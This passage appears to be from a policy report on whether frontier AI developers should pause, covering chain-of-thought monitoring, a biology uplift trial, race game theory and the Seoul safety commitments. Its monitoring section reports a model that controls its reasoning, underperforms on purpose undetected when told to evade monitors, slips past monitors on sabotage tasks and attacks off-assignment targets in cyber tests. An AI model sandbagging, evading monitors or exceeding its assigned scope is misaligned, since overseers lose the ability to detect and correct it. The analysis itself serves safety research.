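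Evidence that the model itself has no harmful goals is much harder to get, because a model may behave well only when it expects to be watched. Developers have therefore relied partly on monitoring the model's written chain of thought. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this a promising but imperfect way to catch a model that intends to misbehave. They warned that it might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it.

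In March 2026 OpenAI was still optimistic. Its paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were bad at controlling what appeared in their reasoning and called this limitation reassuring. A model that can control what appears in its reasoning could leave out whatever a monitor is looking for.

The reassurance lasted about six months. OpenAI tested Astra on more than 13,000 tasks with instructions to alter its reasoning in some way. On reasoning chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words), Astra complied in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded them on sabotage tasks.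 Some successful simulated attacks included no written reasoning.

In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined why models become harder to monitor. It used two rough measures: how well models perform without written reasoning, and how well they control their written reasoning. Some changes in architecture improved unwritten reasoning, as did lower perplexity, the quantity on which Pachocki wants to base common limits. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control. The paper concludes that models "will become harder to monitor" in this way as developers scale them up.

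One reason not to overreact is that the worst results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide. It also found no sign that Astra conceals messages in innocent-looking reasoning, so evasion may be possible mainly on tasks that need little thought. Inc. Russia adds that in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors.

OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This is encouraging, but flags can also fall because the monitors detect less. AISI found that Astra did worse than Sol in simulated cyber exercises, completing an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, against 6.3 per cent for Sol. The rate dropped substantially when AISI told the model that anything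 not listed was off limits.

A developer can make a reasonable safeguards argument about misuse. Its argument about harmful goals is mostly that it has seen few signs of them, using a method it expects to get worse. OpenAI could still contain a model without knowing its goals. Based on tests it ran after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, but the agents that broke in were running in an internal test.

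Competition makes the monitoring problem worse. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power, so a company that keeps its models readable may have higher costs than its rivals. Astra uses looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more work before it writes anything. Several experts told Fortune (2026) they feared other companies would copy the technique and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard. If he is right, companies can't solve this problem separately, but they need only a common rule about design, which is much less restrictive than a halt.

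### What a crossed threshold shows

A model may cross a developer's capability threshold well before it makes a catastrophe much more likely. The best evidence for this in biology comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates.

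For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The assessors did not know who was in which group.

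Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), though the difference was just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked.

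Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95 per cent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), so the models might have made novices somewhat less successful or more than doubled their chances.

The trial couldn't narrow this down because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

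The participants had access to Anthropic's Opus 4 series, which the company had begun releasing a month earlier with stronger protections as a precaution. If all the leading developers had halted together then because none could rule out this danger, they would have stopped over models that made no clear difference to novices. But nobody knew that at the time, because the results came out nine months later.

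The trial provides much less evidence about current models. GPT-5 came out during the trial, and the best score on Epoch's index is now 23 points higher than GPT-5's. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the trial didn't include trained scientists, who might benefit more from the same models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The result also doesn't apply to cyberattacks, where AI agents have already broken into a real company.

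### Defenders and the newest models

In cybersecurity, defenders and attackers look for the same flaws. If a bank's engineers find and fix one first, no attacker can use it against the bank. Open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on AISI's tests, so defenders with the newest closed models have roughly that long to find flaws before anyone can download a model that finds them too. If closed developers halted and open-weight developers didn't, this head start would shrink.

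OpenAI's plan for Astra follows this reasoning. A group of testers gets the model's most advanced cyber abilities first, and a programme called Daybreak Blue then extends them to more defenders. Some defensive work is also urgent. thezvi reports in *AI #197* that in December 2026 eight technology companies and the US government called for a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand attack by quantum computers.

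This argument strongly supports giving defenders early access, but it is a weaker reason to keep training. If training halted, hospitals and banks could still use existing models. Amodei thinks companies get perhaps 5 or 10 per cent of the possible value from current AI. If that is true of security teams, they could do much more with today's models. A fix can also help attackers before it protects everyone, as happened with GLM-5.3 and Firefox. The argument hardly applies to biology, because a software update can't protect people from a new disease.

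### Handing ground to others

Trump's point about China also applies within the United States. By Epoch's August figures, if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had stopped for six months while Meta carried on, Meta would have almost caught up with Anthropic. The public would then have faced about the same capability from a company that had rejected the slowdown. China seems unlikely to readily join a halt, since its foreign ministry criticised fear-driven calls to curb AI, according to NDTV Profit.

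thezvi thinks continuing to try to build superintelligence as things stand is close to insane, but also writes that some new capabilities would be more frightening if American companies with closed models did not have a large lead.

How much this matters depends on how long the halt lasts compared with the lead. The argument also assumes that the leader is safer than whoever would overtake it. That may be true for misuse, if the leader keeps its model closed and well protected. The assumption is less persuasive for loss of control, because a swarm of agents that escapes from an American company can do as much damage as one from a Chinese company.

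### Evidence that would settle it

| Claim | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards can replace inability | Outside testers with full access keep failing to get past them, and monitoring stays reliable as models improve | A model evades its safeguards and does serious harm, or developers can no longer tell good behaviour from concealment |
| Thresholds overstate the danger | A larger trial with current models finds little benefit to novices | Such a trial finds a large benefit, or novices carry out serious attacks with AI help |
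| Defenders need the newest models | Defenders with early access fix flaws before attackers use them | Successful attacks rise after each release despite early access |
| A slowdown hands ground to others | Less careful developers catch up during a pause | Rivals also slow down, or the gap barely changes |

OpenAI's findings on monitoring count against the first claim for harmful goals, though later work suggests otherwise. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a way to train models to write more informative reasoning. The method rewards a model when its reasoning carries more information about its final output. It doesn't reward the model for satisfying a monitor, since that could teach the model to fool the monitor. Bakker and Anwar tried the method on three test models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. If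 the method also works on frontier models with tolerable drawbacks, a developer could use it without asking any rival to stop.

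## Whether being in the same position changes the incentive to stop

The four views disagree partly about what a developer would do if it expected its rivals to stop. Pessimists think it would take the chance to get ahead. Carlsmith and others who favour joint restraint think many developers would stop too, because a catastrophe would hurt them as well. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, helps show what each side must assume.

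### Two versions of the choice

Suppose two developers have both lost their inability arguments, and each must either stop or continue. The table shows how good each outcome is for one of them, where higher numbers are better.

| | Its rival stops | Its rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **It stops** | 4 | 0 |
| **It continues** | 5 or 3 | 2 |

The numbers are invented. They stand for everything the developer cares about, including profit and fear of disaster. The example assumes that both developers have the same payoffs, choose once and at the same time, and can't make a binding agreement.

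If continuing alone is worth 5, the developer should continue whatever its rival does, since it gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival stops and 2 instead of 0 if the rival continues. The rival reasons the same way, so both continue and get 2, although each would get 4 if both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because a developer that is certain its rival will stop still gains by continuing.

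If continuing alone pays only 3, the game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together but can each catch a hare alone. The developer now wants to do whatever its rival does. Let p be the probability that the rival stops:

- Stopping pays 4p on average.
- Continuing pays 3p + 2(1 − p), which is 2 + p.
- Stopping is better if 4p > 2 + p, so p must be more than two-thirds.

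If there is a 75 per cent chance that the rival stops, stopping has an expected value of 3 and continuing 2.75. At 60 per cent, stopping has an expected value of 2.4 and continuing 2.6. Both developers could therefore end up stopping, or both could end up continuing, depending on what each expects the other to do.

There is a little evidence about which game the companies think they are in. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well. Amodei's answer fits either game, since both developers prefer a joint stop to a joint race even in a prisoner's dilemma. Hassabis's answer points more towards a stag hunt because the question assumed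 that the others would stop, though he risked nothing by saying so.

Joint restraint is harder to achieve with more companies. Suppose a developer has four rivals, and the benefit of stopping is lost if even one of them continues. The developer gets 4 for stopping and 3 for continuing if all four rivals stop, but 0 for stopping and 2 for continuing if any of them doesn't. Stopping is therefore the better choice only if the chance that all four rivals stop is above two-thirds. If they decide independently and are equally likely to stop, each must be about 90 per cent likely to do so. Even if each is 80 per cent likely to stop, the chance that all four do is only about 41 per cent.

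Both assumptions in this calculation are pessimistic. Rivals look at much of the same evidence and at one another, so their decisions are probably correlated. If all four always made the same choice, the requirement would fall back to two-thirds. A company six months behind also can't undermine a short pause as much as one three weeks behind. Two leaders might therefore be able to stop with much less trust than a whole industry needs, but only until the others caught up.

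### What a simultaneous loss does to these payoffs

If only one developer has lost its inability argument, its rivals have no safety reason to stop, so the developer should expect them to continue. It then compares 0 for stopping with 2 for continuing, so it continues in both games. If its rivals lose the argument too, they have the same reason to stop. A shared loss helps mainly because a developer that stops no longer has to assume that it will be the only one.

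A shared loss can also make a joint race look worse, because once several models are dangerous, each developer is exposed to its rivals' mistakes as well as its own. If that lowered the stag hunt payoff for both continuing from 2 to 1, a developer would be justified in stopping if it saw only a 50 per cent chance that its rival would stop too.

But developers that lose their arguments together are usually close together in the race, and a close race raises the prize for continuing alone. A company 20 days behind can take first place while the leader pauses briefly, but a company a year behind can't. If the prize rises from 3 to 3.5, the required chance that the other developer will stop rises from two-thirds to 80 per cent. If the prize rises above 4, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and each developer does better by continuing even if it is certain the other will stop.

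With a prize of 3.5 and a payoff of 1 for both continuing, the requirement is again two-thirds. The extra danger and the extra temptation cancel out exactly, but only because of the numbers chosen. This suggests that being in the same position doesn't by itself settle whether companies will stop. How they lost their arguments also matters. A company whose tests have become uninformative may see no reason to think a joint race is any worse than before, but still be tempted by the prize.

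### Racing to the precipice

The best-known formal model of an AI race supports the pessimists. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Chance sets each team's capability, and the team chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score wins the race. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

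A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards the rival. With an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and with an enmity of 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for safety levels that no team would want to change on its own. They did this for three cases: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or every team knows every team's capability. The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas when capability ranges from 0 to 2, which makes the greatest possible difference in capability matter twice as much as dropping every precaution.

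| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the table, more enmity makes a disaster more likely, except when there are two teams and nobody knows any team's capability. The risk is then zero at both levels of enmity. More teams also make a disaster more likely, with an exception when teams know only their own capabilities. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and if capability matters enough, adding teams makes a weak team less likely to win. In all three cases, risk falls as capability matters more relative to cutting corners.

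The most surprising finding is that teams are safest when nobody knows how capable any team is. When they know everything, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.1, its safety level is 0.2. To overtake, the second team would have to lower its own safety level to 0.1, which would give it a 10 per cent chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it gets a 20 per cent chance of an outcome it values half as much, so the two options are worth the same. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would do better by overtaking. At this enmity, a leader ahead by 0.5 or more can be completely safe.

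That result is bad news for developers that know they are level with one another. But the percentages are not forecasts, and nobody knows how to convert a 20-day lead into the model's units. The model also leaves out stopping, which is the option this report is about. Teams choose a safety level once and can't stop, wait or respond to one another. In the model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, whereas in reality several companies can sell dangerous models at the same time. And as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, the model assumes that a disaster hurts every company equally. That assumption is more plausible for a loss of control than for a cyberattack that leads to lawsuits against one developer.

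Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams in an AI race could reduce enmity by sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims, and could then agree to be safer than the model predicts. They also recognise that keeping capabilities secret, which their results sometimes favour, would make such agreements harder to reach.

### Later models

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, are less pessimistic about information, finding that public information is usually less risky than private information. In their model, states that learn about their rivals' capabilities compete less if they find that they are far apart, but drastically reduce safety in order to win if they find that they are close. The second case is the relevant one for developers that have just lost their safety arguments together.

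The assumption that a close race is the most dangerous kind also has exceptions. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version is more likely to win the race and to cause a disaster. Both states would rather lose the race than have a disaster.

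In one of their examples, a state that deploys the best version it can build has an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster at each attempt, while a state that deploys one level below its best has a 1 per cent chance. A state that is one level behind must take the 11 per cent risk to compete. If it catches up, it can deploy an equally powerful version at a 1 per cent risk. So a tie can be safer than a race in which one state is slightly behind, if enmity is high and the weaker technology has a decent chance of winning. If enmity is moderate, or the state behind has little chance of winning, it doesn't deploy until it catches up, so a tie is riskier.

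Stafford and colleagues were writing about great powers. Companies that can still make good profits in second place are probably closer to the case of moderate enmity, in which a tie is riskier. That would change if they thought the first company to automate AI research would gain a permanent lead.

In the same model, making the most powerful version of a technology somewhat safer can raise the total risk, because states that had held it back may decide to deploy it. In an example with low enmity, states always deploy their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17 per cent, but can be more cautious above that. Developers could have the same problem if partial safeguards led them to end a pause before the safeguards were good enough.

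In the models most favourable to joint restraint, companies can watch one another and react. In *Racing to Ruin*, two companies develop AI until they choose to stop for good. If the risk is high compared with the profit from continuing, each wants to stop if and only if its rival does. When a stop is visible at once, the first company to stop knows that its rival will see it and follow, so neither goes beyond a certain point. Fudenberg and Koh say the argument extends to more than two companies. The 90 per cent requirement above comes from a game in which everyone has to guess what the others will do, so it looks too strict for companies that can see each other stop.

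Trust still matters if companies are slow to learn whether a rival has stopped and suspect that it might never stop. With little trust, both companies race until a disaster happens. With a moderate amount, they might stop at once or race to disaster. With a great deal, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. Faster news can tempt each company to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself, so it isn't always better.

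*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers pacing instead of a permanent stop. Two companies choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a steady but slower speed. If the leading company gets ahead of safety research, it risks a disaster that ends both companies' profits.

Suppose that at full speed a company's own progress raises its profits by 20 per cent a year and its rival's progress lowers them by 10 per cent. Safety research moves at half speed, and the risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of it. The result depends on the yearly risk of disaster:

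- **Below 5 per cent, companies can't keep up a shared slowdown.** If both slow to half speed, they give up half of their 10 per cent net growth, which costs more than the risk they avoid.
- **Between 5 and 10 per cent, they may race or slow down together.** Both prefer to slow down together, but a company that slows alone gives up half of the full 20 per cent, since its rival keeps advancing.
- **Above 10 per cent, permanent racing is no longer stable.** A company in the lead would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival didn't.

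AI companies have grown much faster than this. If their own progress raised profits by 100 per cent a year and rivals' progress lowered them by 50 per cent, the two dividing lines would be at 25 and 50 per cent a year. Companies interested only in profit would then race at risks that almost anyone else would find unacceptable. The model shows how self-interest can support a slowdown, but in a booming industry it does so only when the danger is very large.

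Fudenberg and Koh's model also counts a disaster only if it destroys the companies' profits. A biological attack that killed thousands of people might leave a developer in business, so the risk that matters to the company can be much smaller than the risk to the public. They note that pacing would be easier to support if companies took losses to society into account.

Models of states differ on whether fear of a large enough catastrophe leads to restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that racing towards superintelligence carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. In its model, near-equal states race unless they think losing control would be very damaging, in which case a joint pause becomes stable. In some cases the leader pauses but the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

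By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which players deploy early no matter how large the catastrophe would be. The simple game above suggests one way this could happen. If a rival will continue anyway and the catastrophe is equally likely whatever the developer does, the catastrophe makes stopping and continuing worse by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the choice. A catastrophe deters a developer only if stopping makes it less likely, either directly or by persuading others to stop.

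### Five factors that favour cooperation

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. One is trust that the others will cooperate, and the other four correspond to the four payoffs in the table at the start of this section. In the stag hunt, a company does better by stopping only if its rival is more than two-thirds likely to stop. Changing any one of the payoffs by one point in favor of stopping lowers that threshold to one-half.

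| Factor | Helpful change in the example | Likely effect of a simultaneous loss |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The developer thinks its rival is likelier to stop | Mixed: the rival has its own reason to stop, but also more to gain by continuing |
| Shared upside | Both stopping pays 5 instead of 4 | Helpful if the companies can use the time on the same safety problem |
| Low exposure | Stopping alone pays 1 instead of 0 | Unhelpful, since close rivals can overtake within weeks |
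| Low advantage | Continuing alone pays 2 instead of 3 | Unhelpful, since a short burst of work can win first place |
| Shared downside | Both continuing pays 1 instead of 2 | Helpful if the models are really dangerous, but much less so if the tests are merely uninformative |

Askell and colleagues, who then worked at OpenAI, thought that cooperation would probably be harder when the leading companies are close together. Each company then has more to gain by continuing while the others hold back, and its rivals trust it less because they know this. A company that shows it trusts a rival can also give the rival a reason to trust it in return, and distrust spreads in the same way.

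The table suggests that companies could do the most good by agreeing on a short pause and sharing evidence of danger, since they can't easily change how close they are to each other. A short pause limits what a company loses if it turns out to have stopped alone. Sharing evidence leads companies to expect a worse outcome if they all keep racing.

In 2018, OpenAI tried to reduce the pressure to race by promising that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. This promise is much harder to apply when several companies get close at about the same time, because it isn't clear who should help whom.

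### Pressures outside the models

Companies face the same choice repeatedly as they produce new models, which makes restraint easier even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each company pauses until the other breaks the pause, then continues development in every later round. A company that breaks the pause gets 5 instead of 4 in that round, then 2 instead of 4 in every later round. If there is always at least a one-in-three chance of another round, the company gains nothing on average by breaking the pause. The threat of lower payoffs in later rounds fails if a company thinks its next model could win the race outright. Askell and colleagues make a similar point about sudden leaps in AI, which would make the choice more like a single game.

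On balance, staff probably push towards stopping. Askell and colleagues say that motives other than profit, such as not wanting to hurt people, mostly favour caution. A company that ignored the employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter might lose some of them. But employees who own shares have a financial reason to want the company to keep growing, and some staff would rather work wherever the most advanced models are.

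Liability also gives companies a reason to stop, because a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes gains less by continuing. Liability works best for moderate harm that a court can trace to one developer, and is much less effective for the largest disasters.

Investors could push developers toward racing or pausing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, patient companies are more willing to slow down because they give more weight to dangers that build up later in a race. Investors who want quick returns therefore make racing more likely. An investor with shares in several developers might prefer a joint pause, since it matters little to them which one is ahead.

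Developers in the same position can still fail to stop together if they disagree about the danger. Suppose one developer values continuing alone at 3, while its rival thinks AI is fairly safe and values continuing alone at 5. The rival will continue whatever the cautious developer does. If the cautious developer knows this, it will continue too, although it would have willingly stopped alongside a rival that shared its concerns. Better evidence could change the rival's mind, so tests that both developers trust may do more to bring about a joint pause than another promise to stop.

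Askell and colleagues also note that a company can fall short on safety unintentionally, because it didn't foresee the result of spending too little. If an agreement is vague, rivals may also be unable to tell whether a company has broken it. Both problems make a pause more fragile, because a company that wrongly thinks a rival has cheated may start racing again. Forgiving an occasional lapse can prevent this, but it also gives a dishonest company some room to cheat.

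## The Seoul pledge to halt when risks cannot be reduced

Most of the leading developers have promised in writing to stop if they can't make a model safe enough. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, co-hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The best known were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. France's Mistral and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai) also signed, as did Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics and the Technology Innovation Institute. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, bringing the total to 20.

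Of the six developers in Epoch's August comparison, only Moonshot has not signed the Seoul pledge. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records that both have instead joined a Chinese framework, which asks companies to set "realistic safety risk baselines". Even if every signatory stopped, these three major Chinese developers could continue without breaking the pledge.

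### From risk assessment to a halt

The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty. The full text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, has eight numbered paragraphs. The first four lead up to the halt. Each company promises to:

1. assess the risks of its frontier models, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
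2. set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it adequately reduced them, and explain how it chose them;
3. describe the measures that will keep risks within those thresholds;
4. continue developing and deploying a model only if it judges that the remaining risk will stay below the thresholds;
5. "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no measures can keep the risk below them.

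In the other four paragraphs, companies promise to keep improving their methods, make named people responsible for the work, be open about how they carry it out, and explain the role of outsiders. They may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the promise to halt as "a strong pre-commitment" that puts preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure. But how much the promise restrains a company depends on several decisions the company makes for itself.

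The commitments also cover only frontier models, which the text defines as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read literally, this definition could exempt a signatory six months behind the leaders, even if its model was as dangerous as theirs had been when they lost their inability arguments. This exemption is probably unintended, but a company that wanted to avoid its commitments could use it.

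### Who decides that a company must stop

The UK government said when it announced the agreement that the companies had committed not to develop or deploy models if they could not sufficiently reduce the risks. Its summary leaves out the thresholds, which each company writes for itself. Governments may contribute to these "as appropriate" but have no veto.

The companies' thresholds for severe harm differ widely. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's legal compliance framework starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while its Responsible Scaling Policy addresses far larger disasters, such as threats to human existence. Google DeepMind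 gives no figures. A cyberattack on hospitals that killed 200 people would therefore exceed xAI's threshold and the one in Anthropic's compliance framework, but not OpenAI's.

These figures specify how bad a disaster would have to be, but not what probability of disaster the company would accept. Stelling and colleagues found no company that stated its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. So when a company reports that risk is below its threshold, outsiders usually have no number to check.

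A company can also change its thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded them on cyber tests. The final framework, published the following month, omitted them. The commitments allow companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why, so such a change isn't automatically a breach. But a threshold does little to restrain a company that can drop it after a model exceeds it.

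Companies are just as free to decide whether their safeguards are adequate. A measurable standard might be that fewer than 1 per cent of attempts to get round a model's restrictions succeed. None of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored above 10 per cent for setting such standards.

Finally, each company judges whether it has kept its word. An early reaction to the pledge, *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, complained that people paid almost no attention to whether companies followed their safety policies. A year later, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) found that compliance was often still unclear, and noted that Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission outside reviews. Williams and Freund explain that a reviewer checks Anthropic's main procedural commitments once a year. Such a review can establish whether Anthropic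 published a report on time, but not whether Anthropic's threshold was sensible.

### Whether a missing safety argument is enough

Under the Seoul text, what a company must do after losing its inability argument depends on whether it can make any other safety argument. Losing the inability argument does not by itself show that the risk is too high.

The fourth step lets a company continue only if it judges that the remaining risk will stay below its threshold. A company that has no idea how large the risk is can't honestly make that judgment, so it should wait. The promise not to develop or deploy "at all" is harder to trigger, because it applies only when the company concludes that no measures can keep the risk below the threshold, and a company that is merely uncertain hasn't concluded that.

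For example, Anthropic's biology tests were too uninformative to settle whether its model was dangerous. That doubt alone didn't oblige Anthropic to stop, because the company could add protections and judge that these kept the risk low enough. If it had been unable to make that judgment, it should have held the model back, even without proof of danger.

The best reading of the pledge is that a company must halt if it has no safety argument of any kind, but not if it has lost only the inability argument. A company could reasonably object that the commitments never mention safety cases. The commitments also don't specify how much evidence a company needs to support its judgment about risk, so one signatory could rely on a long safety case with outside reviewers and another on a brief discussion among executives.

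The promise not to develop a dangerous model is also difficult to keep, because a company usually learns what a model can do by testing it after training. The company can then stop further training, but to avoid creating the model at all, it would have to predict the danger beforehand. Companies pledged to assess risks before training only "as appropriate".

### How six companies carry out the promise

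The table shows how the halt clause appears in the policies of six signatories. It relies mainly on the December 2025 and June 2026 assessments, so it doesn't cover every later revision.

| Company | Commitment to stop or delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Halt further development at its Critical capability threshold | Leaders can overrule the internal safety group; no commitment to withdraw a model already released |
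| Anthropic | Delay if it is clearly ahead or its rivals are demonstrably safe | No general promise to pause |
| Google DeepMind | Internal review of a safety case before releasing a model that reaches a critical level | Reviewers say its earlier pause commitments are effectively void |
| Meta | In 2025, stop development if safeguards failed | Part of its test asks whether the model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe; reviewers say its commitment has since weakened |
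| Microsoft | No clear, binding commitment, in the judgment of Stelling and colleagues | Scored 25 per cent or less for its halt policy |
| xAI | "May" temporarily shut down a system whose risks are "material and unjustifiable" | No procedure links a crossed threshold to a decision about release |

None of the six clearly promises to stop whenever it lacks a good safety argument. Williams and Freund add that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it couldn't provide the fairly modest protections it still promises whatever its rivals do.

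Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They took many of the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. For their policies on halting, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI shared the top score of 50 per cent, and the other eight companies received 25 per cent or less.

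Those scores measure written commitments, so they are weak evidence of how companies would act. A score of 50 per cent doesn't mean there is an even chance of a halt. That score also seems generous for xAI, which says only that it "may" act. Anthropic's score is out of date because it is based on version 2.2 of the company's policy, which still contained the promise to pause.

In a more recent assessment, the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies, not including Microsoft, on evidence available up to 3 June 2026. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The reviewers found that the first four had weakened or abandoned commitments to pause. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

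The institute is not neutral about pauses. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), and the institute's index credits companies whose leaders or staff support a ban on superintelligence. The institute also had to rely on public documents and what companies told it. But other evidence supports its main finding. Anthropic openly dropped its promise, and Stelling and colleagues separately found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation.

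The two assessments differ over OpenAI partly because they cover different aspects of the same April 2025 framework. Stelling and colleagues credited OpenAI with having a halt commitment, while the institute's reviewers objected that OpenAI could adjust its safeguards in response to its rivals. Both points are fair, since a company can promise to halt and still leave itself a way to avoid halting.

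### Three signatories in one quarter

Suppose that developers A, B and C have all signed the commitments. In January A finds that its newest model can break into well-defended networks. B finds the same in February and C in March, so none of them can still argue that its model is too weak to be dangerous. They might then do the following:

- **A** adds filters and monitoring, judges that the remaining risk is below its threshold, and releases its model.
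- **B** has set its threshold at hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It judges that its model couldn't cause that much harm and releases it with no new safeguards.
- **C** finds that users can easily get round its filters and that nothing else it tries reduces the risk enough. It stops developing the model and doesn't release it.

All three have kept the pledge if they made these judgments honestly and followed their own published procedures. Each had to assess its model, apply its own threshold and be open about how it carried out its policy. Each should also have shared more detailed information with trusted bodies, such as its home government, where appropriate.

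The pledge did not require A to tell B and C what it had found in January. B and C did not have to stop when A found the danger, and A and B did not have to wait while C worked on its safeguards. C therefore bears the disadvantage of stopping alone. The pledge also did not require anyone to add up the risk from the models on the market, because each company compares only its own model with its own threshold.

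The signatories did promise to "work toward information sharing", but didn't specify with whom. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have a separate agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about threats, weaknesses and worrying capabilities. The forum reported in February 2026 that its members had shared such information, but didn't say which companies had shared what, as the Future of Life Institute notes. If A, B and C belonged to the forum, B might hear of A's discovery in January, but it would still be free to release its own model.

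If all three conclude that they can't reduce the risk enough, all three must stop, but each may resume as soon as it is satisfied with its own safeguards. If A resumes in April, B and C have a commercial reason to decide soon afterwards that their own safeguards are good enough too, and nobody has to check whether they are right.

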